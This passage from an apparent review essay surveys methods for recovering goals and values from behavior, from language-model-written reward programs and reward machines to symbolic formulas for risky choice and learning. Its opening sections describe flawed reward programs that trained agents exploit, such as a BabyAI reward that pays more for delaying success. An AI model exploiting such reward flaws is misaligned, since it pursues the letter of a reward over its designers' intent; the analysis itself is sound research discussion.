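GRACE made the kind of mistake that easy negatives allow. On OpenTwoDoors it often proposed rewards that ignored the order in which the agent opened the doors. On SortColors it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. Sapora and colleagues say that one relevant negative example easily fixes such errors. But somebody has to know which example is relevant, and nobody knows that for a real person's values. Step 4 is meant to find such examples automatically, since an agent trained on a flawed reward tends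 to exploit the flaw. GRACE used that step only in MuJoCo, repeating it ten times.

### Reshaping can change the goal

On OpenTwoDoors, agents trained on an early, unshaped reward got stuck, and reshaping the reward greatly improved their learning speed and final performance. However, a reward that rises all along the expert's route also rewards following that route, not only reaching the goal. Potential-based shaping would avoid this problem, but GRACE does not require the language model to use it.

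A published BabyAI program can reward an agent more for delaying success than for finishing at once. It gives 100 points when the agent faces the target, which ends the episode. At every other step it gives 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the target in squares, so an agent that stands next to the target but faces away gets 0.5 per step. Training used a discount factor of 0.999, so putting off the 100 points by one step reduces their value by only about 0.1. In a 100-step episode, an agent that starts beside the target gets 100 for turning to it at once and about 138 for waiting until the last step. The bot that gave the demonstrations solves levels as directly as it can, so the program's best policy differs from the bot's.

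The success rate does not reflect this difference, because an agent that turns to the ball at the last moment still succeeds. With episodes of a different length or a bigger bonus for being close, the same flaw could produce an agent that never finishes. If the bonus had the potential-shaping form, standing still beside the ball would reduce the agent's reward by 0.0005 per step, and the agent would have no reason to wait.

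### Sketches completed from demonstrations

Zhou and Li's method, programmatic reward design by example, leaves less to the search because a person writes the sketch of a reward program and only its numbers are inferred from demonstrations. Zhou and Li tested it on three kinds of maze. In DoorKey, the agent unlocks a door to reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it searches rooms for a key and then fetches a ball from a locked room. In ObstructedMaze, the keys are inside boxes and other balls block the doors.

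With ten demonstrations, the method trained agents faster than the maze's own reward did in all three mazes. GAIL and a related neural method, GAN-GCL, stayed near zero on DoorKey and failed on KeyCorridor. One demonstration worked as well as ten in these two mazes, while ObstructedMaze needed about six. The programs also worked in larger mazes. For example, a program learned in a two-room ObstructedMaze trained agents in one with up to nine rooms, again faster than the maze's own reward did.

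Zhou and Li tested how much the demonstrations contributed by filling the sketches with random numbers that obeyed the designer's constraints. In DoorKey, random numbers still worked better than the maze's own reward, though the learned ones worked best. In KeyCorridor, random numbers worked worse than the maze's own reward. In ObstructedMaze, performance with random numbers was good at first but then tended to fall. The demonstrations therefore matter, especially in the harder mazes, but a good part of the gain in DoorKey comes from the sketch.

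The sketches contain a lot of human insight. The one for KeyCorridor keeps a list of doors the agent has already opened, so that it can stop giving rewards for them. The one for ObstructedMaze waits until the agent unlocks a door, then goes back and rewards the earlier actions that made this possible. GAIL had no such help, so its failure is weak evidence about whether programs work better than networks in general.

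The experiment also cannot show that the learned values are correct. These mazes give reward only for reaching the goal or picking up the target ball, so there is no true value for picking up a key to check the learned value against. Zhou and Li show that their programs are useful for training and transfer to bigger mazes, but this generalization leaves open whether the expert cares about keys at all.

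### Goals that depend on history

GRACE's trouble with the order of two doors shows how hard it is to express a goal that spans many steps as a reward on single steps. Once both doors are open, the grid looks the same whichever one the agent opened first. GRACE's programs can keep a record of the past, but the search does not favor programs that do if the negative examples never show the wrong order.

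Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, make history part of the language by inferring specifications, which are yes-or-no rules about a whole run, such as "reach the charger and never touch water". Their method searches a large pool of candidate rules for the one that the demonstrations make most probable. Specifications are easy to combine, because joining two rules with "and" gives a rule that requires both. Adding two reward functions doesn't guarantee this, because a large enough reward for reaching the charger can outweigh the penalty for touching water.

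The number of possible runs grows exponentially with their length, which made early versions of this inference slow. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) cuts the running time from exponential to polynomial by encoding the possible runs compactly. The set of possible rules is often infinite. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) turns the search for a rule into a series of simpler problems, each of which involves finding a small automaton that accepts some example sequences and rejects others.

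*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) instead restricts every rule to a combination of conditions that must always hold, subtasks that the agent must complete at some point, and an order between subtasks. The method also learns from runs that somebody has labeled unacceptable. These can include near misses that a random agent rarely produces, such as a run that completes every subtask but in the wrong order.

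A reward machine adds numerical rewards to this kind of memory. It has a few nodes that record progress, and events move the agent between nodes and give a reward. Suppose a guard patrols rooms A, B, C and D in that order. From the same doorway, the guard heads for B after visiting A and for C after visiting B. A reward that depends only on location can't explain this, but a reward machine with four nodes can.

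Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) recover such machines from behavior in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*. If the guard acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. The method collects all such pairs of histories and gives them to a solver, which looks for the smallest machine that sends the two histories in each pair to different nodes. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method then finds the rewards.

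The team proved that histories of length |S| × u² are always enough to find a machine that produces the same behavior, where |S| is the number of states and u is the largest number of nodes allowed. For a patrol on a 4-by-4 grid and a limit of four nodes, that means 256 steps, but 6 were enough in practice. The solver found six machines that differed only in the numbering of their nodes. Histories of 9 steps worked equally well for a three-stage block-stacking task.

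In another stacking task, the robot had to build one stack and then another without passing through a forbidden arrangement. If it succeeded, it got a reward of 1 forever after. If it passed through the forbidden arrangement, it got 0.2 once and then nothing. After either outcome, its actions no longer affected its reward, so it acted at random. With four nodes allowed, more than 1,000 machines fitted this behavior. With three, the solver found one smaller than the true machine.

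Three nodes are enough because one final node can stand for both endings, with different rewards for entering it. The robot would behave the same under either machine, but only the larger one records whether the job ended in success or failure. Because this distinction never showed in the robot's behavior, a preference for small machines removed it, even though it was part of the true goal.

### Recovering the vocabulary

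These methods need somebody to say in advance which events matter, such as "entered room A". That is a strong assumption for human values, because part of the problem is finding out which events matter. *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) instead works from camera images of an expert building a pyramid of blocks and treats clusters of similar images as subgoals, but a person would still have to work out what each cluster means.

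In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) recover the events along with the reward machine. In one task, a simulated robot on a 4-by-4 grid carried goods from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding a four-square danger zone. The solver received only the squares the robot visited and the probability of each action after each history. From histories of 9 steps, it correctly separated the pickup point, the drop-off point, the danger zone and the ordinary squares. All 12 of its solutions were the same machine under different names.

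Checking every pair of histories takes a lot of memory. For the patrol task, histories of up to 9 steps gave 414 million pairs and took up about 25 gigabytes. The team therefore also tried an algorithm that chooses which histories to ask about. It looks for a pair that about half of the remaining machines send to the same node and the other half send to different nodes, so that the answer can eliminate half the candidates. This method found the true machine by a history length of 13 in 96.6% of 30 trials, using less than 1% of the memory. With randomly chosen questions, an average of 378 candidates remained.

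Both papers give the solver the exact probabilities of an optimal agent's actions, which nobody has for a person. Estimating them could take millions of recorded runs, as it did in Shehab, Tercan and Ozay's work on changing rewards. The journal version of the 2025 paper, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, adds a robotic arm and real data from experiments with mice, but the mice's true reward machines are unknown.

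### Goals that people wrote themselves

Nearly all of these demonstrators were programs or trained agents that acted optimally or close to it, so the tests avoid the problem of telling values from mistakes. The goals were also short enough to write in a few lines, such as patrolling four rooms or facing a ball, and the experimenters usually chose goals that their languages could express. A method for recovering human values must pass such tests, but passing them is far from enough to show that it can recover those values.

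Goals that people make up are more varied. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked participants to invent single-player games in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys. They then translated the 98 games by hand into programs that score a player's actions. For example, a game might award points for each ball thrown from the rug into a bin.

The team then counted the building blocks of these programs, treating blocks that differed only in their objects as the same structure. The five most common structures made up 47.5% of all uses, but 63 of the 126 structures appeared only once. A search that favors common structures would therefore find much of a typical game quickly but miss the parts unique to it. Like the robot programs that Correa and colleagues studied, these games support a prior that favors reused parts, although the researchers'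 own translation may have made the games look more alike than they were.

That study models how people create goals. A follow-up, *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* by Davidson, Todd and colleagues, tries to infer them from behavior. Participants played a game similar to Angry Birds, in which they chose the power and angle at which to launch a ball. They invented goals, wrote down how many points each outcome was worth, and demonstrated each goal with at least six shots. One participant gave 10 points for landing the ball in a basket and 2 for breaking a box. A language model drafted a program for each of the 394 goals, and the researchers checked the drafts, correcting them where necessary.

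The inference method computes the points that each of the 36,000 combinations of power and angle would earn under a given goal. It gives some credit to shots that land close to a good one, then turns the points into probabilities with softmax. Given a participant's shots and two to eight candidate goals for the same level, it picks the goal that makes the shots most probable. It beat chance for every number of candidates and on every level, though the researchers describe it as far from perfect.

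A single shot reveals little about the participant's goal. On goals that the researchers had not used to tune the method, the average log-probability of a shot under the participant's own goal was −9.61, compared with −10.49 if shots were completely random. A typical shot was therefore only about 2.4 times as probable under the participant's goal as under random shooting.

Poor aim explains part of this. Participants scored worse on goals where a slight error in power or angle lost many points (a correlation of −0.52), so a method that assumes good shots works worst on goals that require precision. The method also assumes that people are trying for the highest score, but someone demonstrating a game may miss on purpose to show what loses points.

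This is the only test here that combines goals people wrote themselves with their own imperfect attempts to reach them, but it is much easier than recovering a program. The true program is already written and always among the candidates, so the method never has to search for it. The researchers leave that search to future work. They also required every goal to be objectively measurable and reasonably achievable. This made the answers checkable but excluded goals such as being a good host, for which most people could not write a table of points.

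## Formulas recovered from one-off human choices

For most human choices, nobody can write down the true goal in advance, so researchers can only check whether a recovered formula predicts new choices and whether its parts make sense. Choices between gambles are a good starting point because every payoff and probability is a known number. Each choice is also a single step, so potential shaping cannot obscure the goal. Scholars have proposed formulas for such choices for almost 300 years, and researchers can use a search to try to rediscover or beat them.

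### Expected utility and prospect theory

Suppose a man can take $40 for sure or a 50% chance of $100. The gamble pays $50 on average, so someone who maximizes expected value takes it. Expected utility theory allows for people who prefer the $40. It replaces each payoff x with its utility u(x) before averaging:

V = Σ p × u(x)

If u(x) = √x, the sure $40 is worth 6.32 and the gamble is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. The man takes the $40 because each extra dollar matters less to him than the one before.

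Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, from 1979, adds two ideas. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses usually weigh more than equal gains, which psychologists call loss aversion. People also replace each probability p with a decision weight π(p):

V = Σ π(p) × u(x)

One popular weighting function is π(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.65), where the constant 0.65 is illustrative. It gives a 1% chance a weight of about 7% and a 50% chance a weight of about 45%, so someone who weighs chances this way overvalues long shots and slightly undervalues coin flips.

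Curved utility and distorted probabilities can explain the same choice. If a man values every dollar equally but treats a 50% chance of $100 as a 35% chance, the gamble is worth only $35 to him, so he still takes a sure $40 instead. An adviser who wants to give him what he values should respect the choice if it comes from curved utility, but may want to correct it if it comes from distorted probabilities.

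Even many choices may not settle which formula describes a person's values. In *Accelerating Understanding of Scientific Experiments with End to End Symbolic Regression*, Aréchiga, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on synthetic data to take a table of numbers and output a formula that fits it. When given people's choices between pairs of gambles with one prize each, the network returned a well-known rule, which is to choose the gamble with the larger p × x^α. Here p is the chance of winning, x is the prize, and a higher α means more tolerance for risk. With α = 0.5, the formula is p × √x. The formula p² × x describes someone who values every dollar equally and underweights every chance short of certainty, but it always ranks two such gambles in the same order as p × √x because it is the square of that formula.

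The study is weak evidence for symbolic regression. The network's training set already contained the rule's structure, so the network only had to recognize it, and Aréchiga and colleagues reported no accuracy for the rule.

### A large dataset and its neural benchmarks

Gambles with several prizes can separate the two explanations, but fitting flexible models to them takes a lot of data. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected a dataset called choices13k and analyzed 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. Each participant's pay depended on one of their choices, picked at random. The team then trained neural networks under looser and looser constraints:

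- Neural expected utility learns the shape of u but uses the stated probabilities.
- Neural prospect theory also learns the shape of π.
- A value-based network can combine a gamble's payoffs and probabilities in any way, but still scores each gamble on its own.
- An unconstrained network sees both gambles at once and predicts how many people choose each.

Accuracy was the share of gamble pairs for which a model predicted the majority's choice, measured on about 1,000 pairs not used to train it. Neural expected utility scored 81.41% and neural prospect theory 82.33%. The learned curves had familiar shapes, with utility flattening as payoffs grew and people overweighting low and medium probabilities, though by much less than prospect theory usually assumes. None of 21 other well-known theories predicted the choices better than prospect theory.

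The unconstrained network reached 84.81%. Prediction improved most when the network received both gambles at once, so the value people put on a gamble seems to depend on the other gamble. No formula that scores gambles one at a time can capture that dependence, whatever its length.

Peterson and colleagues found that prospect theory did worst, relative to the unconstrained network, when every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other, and when people had to choose between a likely loss and high uncertainty. They therefore built a "mixture of theories", which has two utility curves and two weighting curves and blends them differently for each pair of gambles. One utility curve shows loss aversion and the other weights gains and losses equally. This model reached 84.15%. It is only partly readable, because people can read the four curves but neural networks control how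 they are blended.

### From expected value to prospect theory

Hong and colleagues ran their symbolic regression on choices13k to see whether it would find the classical theories. The first four rows of the table come from the Pareto frontier it found, and the last four are the neural models from 2021. Squared error measures how far the predicted share of people choosing a gamble is from the actual share. The two squared errors for the neural models come from *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025).

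| Model | Nodes | Accuracy | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-value form | 10 | 77.2% | 0.0256 |
| Expected-utility form | 14 | 81.3% | 0.0221 |
| Prospect-theory form | 30 | 82.4% | 0.0200 |
| Largest formula | 38 | 81.1% | 0.0190 |
| Neural expected utility | – | 81.41% | – |
| Neural prospect theory | – | 82.33% | 0.0204 |
| Mixture of theories | – | 84.15% | 0.0113 |
| Unconstrained network | – | 84.81% | – |

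Allowing the utility function to curve adds four nodes to the formula and raises accuracy by 4.1 points. Moving from there to the prospect-theory form adds another 16 nodes but raises accuracy by only 1.1 points.

Hong and colleagues report that their prospect-theory formula is more accurate than the neural version, but the difference is only 0.07 percentage points and the test data probably differ. Peterson and colleagues averaged 50 runs, each with about 9,000 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. Hong and colleagues give no split for this dataset, and they count 8,931 pairs instead of 9,831, possibly because two digits were swapped. Even with identical data, accuracy measured on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. The results suggest that a formula with eight constants predicts about as well as a neural network with the same theory built in.

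The gap to the best models is larger than the accuracies suggest. Accuracy measures only whether a model picks the gamble that the majority prefers, so a prediction of 55% counts as correct even when the true share is 95%. By squared error, the prospect-theory formula is typically off by about 14 percentage points and the mixture of theories by about 11. These figures also come from different test sets. But neural prospect theory has nearly the same error as the formula, so the structure of the theory probably explains most of the gap.

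"Rediscovered" also overstates what the search did. Its language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was surely trained on text about prospect theory, and its prompt described it as an expert in behavioral decision models. Genetic programming on its own did worse than the full system. The experiment shows that the system can find and fit a good known theory, which is useful, but it gives little indication of whether the system would have found prospect theory in 1978, before the theory was published.

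PySR, which had no language model, struggled to find meaningful formulas. It received each pair of gambles as a flat list of up to 36 numbers, with up to nine payoffs and nine probabilities per gamble. Comparing two expected values takes 71 nodes with the full list, but only seven in Hong and colleagues' trees, which keep payoffs and probabilities as whole lists. PySR's failure is therefore stronger evidence of a problem with the data format than of a weakness in genetic programming.

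### What the printed formulas allow

A formula can have the shape of a theory without obeying it. The expected-utility form on the frontier is

score = c₁ × Σ p_A × x_A^c₂ − c₃ × Σ p_B × x_B^c₄

where A and B are the two gambles. Expected utility theory uses one utility function for both, so it requires c₁ = c₃ and c₂ = c₄. The search did not impose this. Suppose c₁ and c₃ are both 1, c₂ is 0.5 and c₄ is 0.6:

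| Option A | Option B | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 for sure | 50% chance of $100 | 6.32 | 7.92 | The gamble |
| 50% chance of $100 | $40 for sure | 5.00 | 9.15 | The $40 |

With these constants, the man takes whichever option comes second. That could be a real bias toward one position, but it isn't a preference about money. The expected-value and prospect-theory forms also have separate constants for A and B. Hong and colleagues print the constants as symbols, so the fitted values could be nearly equal or far apart. Using the same constants for both options would halve their number and show how much of the accuracy depends on the labels.

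The prospect-theory form also leaves out loss aversion, though it keeps the theory's curved utility and probability weighting. It raises the size of each payoff to a power and then restores the sign, so within each option a loss of $50 counts exactly as much as a gain of $50.

The largest formula compares the gambles twice, with different constants each time. One comparison counts only when A comes out ahead, and the other only when B does. The formula has ten constants and the lowest squared error on the frontier, but it is less accurate than the 14-node formula. The best formula therefore depends on whether the goal is to predict which gamble most people choose or the exact share who choose each gamble.

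### When the display changes the formula

Hong and colleagues then used the method on a task without an established theory. They recruited 2,640 people and excluded six for answering too quickly. Each participant played a supplier who could promote a product to one of two customers, raising that customer's chance of buying. Participants could earn a bonus that depended on the total number of purchases. In one problem, the promotion would raise customer A's chance from 10% to 11%, or customer B's from 5% to 10%. The expected gain in sales depends only on the size of the increase, so B is the better choice.

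Half the participants saw only these chances. The other half also saw the resulting probabilities of zero, one and two purchases, which are tedious to work out by hand. Everyone answered 15 problems twice, once with a payoff of 30 per purchase and once with 100.

Both groups tended to choose the customer with the larger increase. When the increases were equal, both tended to choose the customer who was already more likely to buy, which makes total sales less variable. This tendency was clearly weaker among people who saw the full distribution. When the payoff was raised, the change in one group's choices on a given problem was unrelated to the change in the other's. Expected sales were about the same in both groups, so seeing the full distribution did not help people earn more.

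The recovered formulas also differed. Without the distribution, a four-node formula that compares the two customers' chances after the promotion predicted the majority's choice in 86.8% of test problems. With the distribution, the same formula was right in 72.7%, and an eight-node formula that also compared the two increases was right in 76.0%. Every more accurate formula for this group included the expected payoff, and one with 16 nodes was right in 82.7%.

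Hong and colleagues also applied a 12-node formula from the first group to the second. They measured its cross-entropy, an average penalty for giving low probability to what people chose. The result was 0.684, barely better than the 0.693 of a constant guess. Adding a prospect-theory term computed from the displayed distribution lowered it to 0.617, about the same as the 0.618 of the best formula found directly on the second group's choices.

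Both groups had the same customers, payoffs and problems, and participants were assigned at random, so the groups are unlikely to have valued money differently. The formulas differ because the display changed which numbers people paid attention to, so the formulas partly describe the planner. A machine that used the four-node formula as a utility function would promote to a customer whose chance of buying rises from 80% to 85% rather than one whose chance rises from 10% to 20%, which halves the gain in expected sales.

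The formulas here can also depend on arbitrary labels. The researchers swapped the names A and B at random, so a customer's name should not matter. But a six-node formula on the frontier raises the difference in chances to a power equal to customer A's initial chance. Suppose one customer goes from 10% to 20% and the other from 50% to 60%. The formula scores the second customer's lead at 0.91 if the first customer is A, and at 0.63 if the second one is. Hong and colleagues warn that an expression can approximate behavior very well without matching the computations in people's heads.

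*OptScientist* (Ma, Liang and Zhu, 2026) finds a formula indirectly, by first training a neural network to give observed choices high scores and then running symbolic regression on those scores. The network's last layer is structured as an optimization problem. This approach filters out noise, but any mistakes the network makes carry over into the formula. In tests with finitely many outcomes to choose from, the method ranked the outcomes perfectly in 88 of 99 problems derived from physics equations, where the right answer was known.

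Ma and colleagues found a formula for human choices under risk and ambiguity that combines expected reward, a mental penalty for switching and the reward from options not taken. They report that it predicts new choices about as well as leading alternatives while using few parameters. The switching penalty could reflect either a real dislike of switching or habit.

### Formulas for groups and text for individuals

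Hong and colleagues fitted formulas to the share of people who made each choice. If half the population always takes the $40 and the other half always takes the gamble, the formula that best fits the average describes someone who is indifferent between the two, even though nobody in the population is.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Decision Modeling*, tried to model individuals more closely with a system called ATHENA. It first groups people by gender, age and income. For each group, a language model proposes utility formulas, then uses the best and worst of each batch to propose more. ATHENA then writes a short text about each person's preferences and revises it to better predict that person's choice. Finally, a language model predicts the choice from the formula and the text.

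The team tested ATHENA on 500 Swiss travelers, who each chose between train, car and a proposed high-speed metro for two trips, and on 300 people's COVID-19 vaccination decisions. Both tasks have three options, so assigning each equal probability gives a cross-entropy of 1.10.

| Method | Travel: accuracy | Travel: cross-entropy | Vaccine: accuracy | Vaccine: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
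| Multinomial logit | 61.0% | 0.84 | 41.5% | 1.05 |
| Group formulas only | 65.7% | 2.60 | 60.7% | 1.04 |
| Random forest | 71.0% | 0.74 | 63.0% | 0.73 |
| Group formulas and personal text | 81.3% | 1.09 | 73.5% | 0.76 |

The group formulas were more accurate than the economists' standard model but less accurate than a random forest, an ordinary machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. Their cross-entropy on the travel data is much worse than guessing, which means they often gave high probability to the wrong choice. The large gains came from adding the text. All of these results are from single runs. The language model was GPT-4o mini, from 2024, so a current model might find better formulas.

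The published formulas are also hard to defend as statements of what people value. This is the metro formula for women aged 39 to 54 with a middle income:

u = K₁ × (metro time + luggage + age + male) + C₂ × (first class + income) − C₃ × (time between trains + rail pass + male)

Everyone in this group is a woman, so "male" is always zero. One coefficient covers both travel time and age, so a unit of age counts as much as a unit of travel time. The metro fare is missing from this formula, although it appears in the same group's formula for the car. A reader can follow each term, but would be unwise to conclude that these women don't care what the metro costs.

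The personal texts are easier to read and even less tied to the data. One describes a traveler who wants to save money, values Wi-Fi and food on board, and considers carbon footprints. The data listed for his trip cover times, fares, train frequency, and details such as his age and luggage, but not Wi-Fi, food or emissions. The language model seems to have added these preferences to describe a plausible person. If his text predicts his choices well, that may be because of the part about money, and nothing in the test checks the rest.

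The 73.5% vaccine result may also partly reflect the tuning itself. The second stage tunes each person's text on that person's own choice, and the vaccine data contain only one choice per person, so there is no second choice on which to test the text.

### Explanations in words

Zhu and colleagues trained a language model to explain choices in ordinary language instead of formulas. The model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, read a pair of gambles from choices13k, wrote out its reasoning, and predicted what share of people would choose each. In one pair, people could take $27 for sure or a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92, and about 71% chose the gamble. The model wrote 12 answers for each pair, and reinforcement learning rewarded more accurate predictions, with a small bonus for putting the reasoning first.

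On 1,462 test problems, the trained model had a mean squared error of 0.0148. Two versions of the same model trained to predict without explaining scored 0.0144 and 0.0155. None of the differences were statistically significant, but producing explanations took far more computation. The first model's error is lower than that of every formula on Hong and colleagues' frontier and higher than that of the mixture of theories, although the test sets differ.

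About a third of the written reasons concerned expected value, and about another third concerned risk aversion. Loss aversion and a preference for certainty also came up. But the model writes a new explanation for each problem, which can emphasize risk aversion in one and a taste for risk in the next. The explanations therefore don't provide a single rule that people could check against a new case, as a formula would.

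To test whether the model's explanations follow the data, Zhu and colleagues replaced the human choices with those of a simulated agent that always took the higher expected value. The explanations soon dealt mainly with computing and comparing expected values, which is correct. But they still sometimes mentioned risk aversion, which the simulated agent did not have. The researchers suspect this happened because the prompt still hinted that the choices were human. Some of the reasons the model gives for real people's choices may likewise come from general descriptions of people in its training text.

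The quality of the explanations also depends on the model. A smaller one, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, failed to compute expected values in its reasoning, and it predicted choices significantly worse after reinforcement learning than after ordinary fine-tuning. Without explanations, it predicted choices about as well as the larger model. Zhu and colleagues doubt that this kind of training can produce new theories, since it seems to bring out ideas the model already has. In their example, a language model trained only on text from before prospect theory would probably not come up with it.

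## Programs recovered from behavior over time

A formula for one-off gambles needs no memory, but most behavior depends on how earlier attempts turned out. The commuter tries a new route, likes it, and takes it again. The data don't include what she remembers, so a search has to infer how many things she tracks, how each changes, and how they lead to a choice. Programs suit this problem because they can store and update numbers.

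### The bandit task

Researchers often study such learning with a bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In the version that Miller, Eckstein and colleagues describe in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, a rat repeatedly chooses left or right and gets either a reward or nothing. The chance of a reward on each side drifts over time, so the rat has to keep learning.

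The simplest standard model, Q-learning, keeps one number Q for each option, which is a running average of the rewards it has paid recently. After each choice, the model updates the chosen option:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × reward

The learning rate α sets how much the latest reward counts. The other option's Q stays the same. The next choice follows softmax, with the Qs as the utilities. Suppose α is 0.3, β is 3 and both Qs start at 0.5. A reward on the left raises Q_left to 0.65, and the rat then has a 61% chance of going left again. If the second visit gives no reward, Q_left falls to 0.455 and the chance of going left falls to 47%.

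Q, which psychologists call an "action value", is a belief about how much reward an option will bring. The rat's wants enter the model only through the reward term, which the researchers set to 1 when the rat is rewarded and 0 when it is not. The search is usually for the learning rule, with these values fixed in advance.

### CogFunSearch and the gap to neural networks

Researchers have extended Q-learning by hand, adding features such as forgetting or perseveration, a tendency to repeat recent choices. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) automates this work with CogFunSearch, an adaptation of FunSearch, in which a language model edits programs and an evaluator scores them. Each program takes the last choice, the last reward and a memory, and returns an updated memory and a probability for each possible next choice.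 The language model writes the program's structure, and an ordinary optimizer fits constants such as the learning rate. On bandit data from people, rats and fruit flies, the programs it found predicted each species' choices better than the best hand-made models.

It is less clear how the programs compared with neural networks. *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (2025), an early version of the work by Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, covered only rats and found that a simple unconstrained network significantly outperformed the programs. A few days later, Castro's thread about the three-species paper, *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models* (2025), described the programs as "on par with" a fully trained recurrent network, a neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next. In a later paper, however,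 an overlapping team counts this work among the earlier searches that had not matched deep networks. Together, these accounts suggest that the programs closed much of the gap but not all of it.

The early version also found that prompts describing the dataset and suggesting reinforcement learning produced better programs than uninformative prompts. Some of what the search finds therefore comes from existing theory, as with the "rediscovery" of prospect theory.

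### A closer match, at the cost of length

*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* by Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) introduced DataDIVER, which splits the search into two stages. The first uses AlphaEvolve to find the programs that fit best, regardless of length. The second starts from the first stage's Pareto frontier and looks for the program with the lowest Halstead effort that stays above a minimum fit. The team set three minimums, which preserve 50%, 75% or 90% of the best program's improvement in fit over the hand-made model. Another language model then rewrites each program to make it easier to read, and an automatic check on random inputs confirms that its outputs have not changed.

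The search used half of the subjects in each dataset, and the table gives results for the other half. Fit is the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the subjects' choices, so differences are in percentage points.

| Subjects and task | Best-fitting programs against hand-made model | Against recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| People, four keys | 5.8 ahead | 0.9 behind |
| Rats, two ports | 0.50 ahead | No significant difference |
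| Flies, two odors | 0.51 ahead | 0.14 ahead |
| Monkeys, three images | 0.47 ahead | 1.0 ahead |
| Rats, two-step task | 1.4 ahead | 0.17 ahead |

On average, the programs and the networks did equally well. The monkey result is weak evidence about programs, though, because the network did worse there than even the hand-made model, probably for lack of data. On the human data, the network did better than the program, even though it used one set of weights for everyone while the program's constants were tuned to each person.

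The programs in this table are also not readable. They have 12.7 times the Halstead effort of the hand-made models, and Kasenberg and colleagues describe them as repetitive and overwhelmingly long. Programs simplified to the lowest floor have only about 59% of the hand-made models' Halstead effort. The team found these easy to understand, while those at the middle floor took moderate effort to understand and those at the highest often could not be fully understood. Of the 58 programs, 54 still predicted significantly better than the hand-made models, so a readable program can beat a hand-made model. But the programs that are easiest to read keep only about half of the best program's lead over the hand-made model, so they probably predict less well than the network on every dataset except the monkeys'.

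### Reading a program line by line

In the human task, people pressed one of four keys and received between 1 and 100 points. Kasenberg and colleagues combined the mechanisms that recurred in the discovered programs into one program by hand. In simplified form, it does the following after each key press:

1. Replace the pressed key's value with the points it just paid.
2. Update a running average of recent points from all keys.
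3. Move the value of every other key a little toward that average.
4. Strengthen the tendency to repeat the pressed key. After a long run on one key, a single press of another key resets this tendency to zero.
5. Turn the values and the tendency to repeat into choice probabilities.

The first line differs from Q-learning, which would move the value only part of the way. Because of the third line, a good result on one key also makes all the others look better.

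Together, these lines lead to an odd prediction. Suppose all four keys start with a value of 50 and someone presses key A twice. The first press yields either 80 or 20, and the second yields 40. The table uses a learning rate of 0.3 for Q-learning. For the discovered rule, the average moves 20% of the way toward each new result, and the other keys' values move 10% of the way toward the average.

| Points from key A | Q-learning: A | Q-learning: other keys | Discovered rule: A | Discovered rule: other keys |
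|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, then 40 | 53.3 | 50 | 40 | 50.8 |
| 20, then 40 | 40.7 | 50 | 40 | 48.8 |

Under Q-learning, the earlier 80 makes another press of A more likely. Under the discovered rule, A is worth 40 regardless of the earlier reward, but the earlier 80 raises the value of the alternatives, so it makes switching more likely. The human data matched the discovered rule, as a high reward on the latest press made people repeat it, while high rewards between two and ten presses back made them switch.

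The data also supported a prediction from the fourth line. The chance that someone would return to a key after trying another rose with the length of their earlier run on it, up to about five presses, and then fell. Standard models imply that it would keep rising.

These checks are more convincing than a good fit alone, because nobody had designed the search to reproduce either pattern. But they used the same dataset, so they do not yet test predictions about a new experiment.

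The first line also shows why reading the code is not enough, because the code can contain a mechanism that the data do not require. When the researchers first read the programs, they seemed to update the pressed key's value gradually, as in Q-learning. The researchers then ran an automatic test that deletes or simplifies one operation at a time and measures the loss in fit. The test showed that simply overwriting the old value was enough.

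### An equation for changing beliefs

A search is easier if people report estimates that are normally hidden. LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, asked participants to inspect phones from a factory, one at a time. After seeing whether each phone worked, participants estimated the probability that the next one would work. The true probability drifted, and participants earned three cents for each estimate within 5% of it.

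The researchers used SINDy, an equation-discovery method that starts with a list of candidate terms and uses repeated regressions to keep only a few. The list included past estimates, outcomes, exponentials and terms that fade with time. Data from 455 people gave this equation:

change in Q = 0.11 × r − 0.24 × Q²

Here r is 1 for a working phone and 0 for a defective one, and Q is the person's current estimate. The paper prints the left side as the next estimate, but its analysis treats it as the change in the estimate. A second study, with 177 people and a faster drift, gave the same form with constants of 0.10 and 0.17.

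Under the usual linear rule, change in Q = α(r − Q), estimates settle around the true rate. Under the new equation, they stop changing on average when Q² equals 0.11/0.24 times the true rate. Estimates settle at about 64% if 90% of the phones work, and at about 20% if 10% work. People who follow the new equation would therefore underestimate high rates and overestimate low ones, however long they watched.

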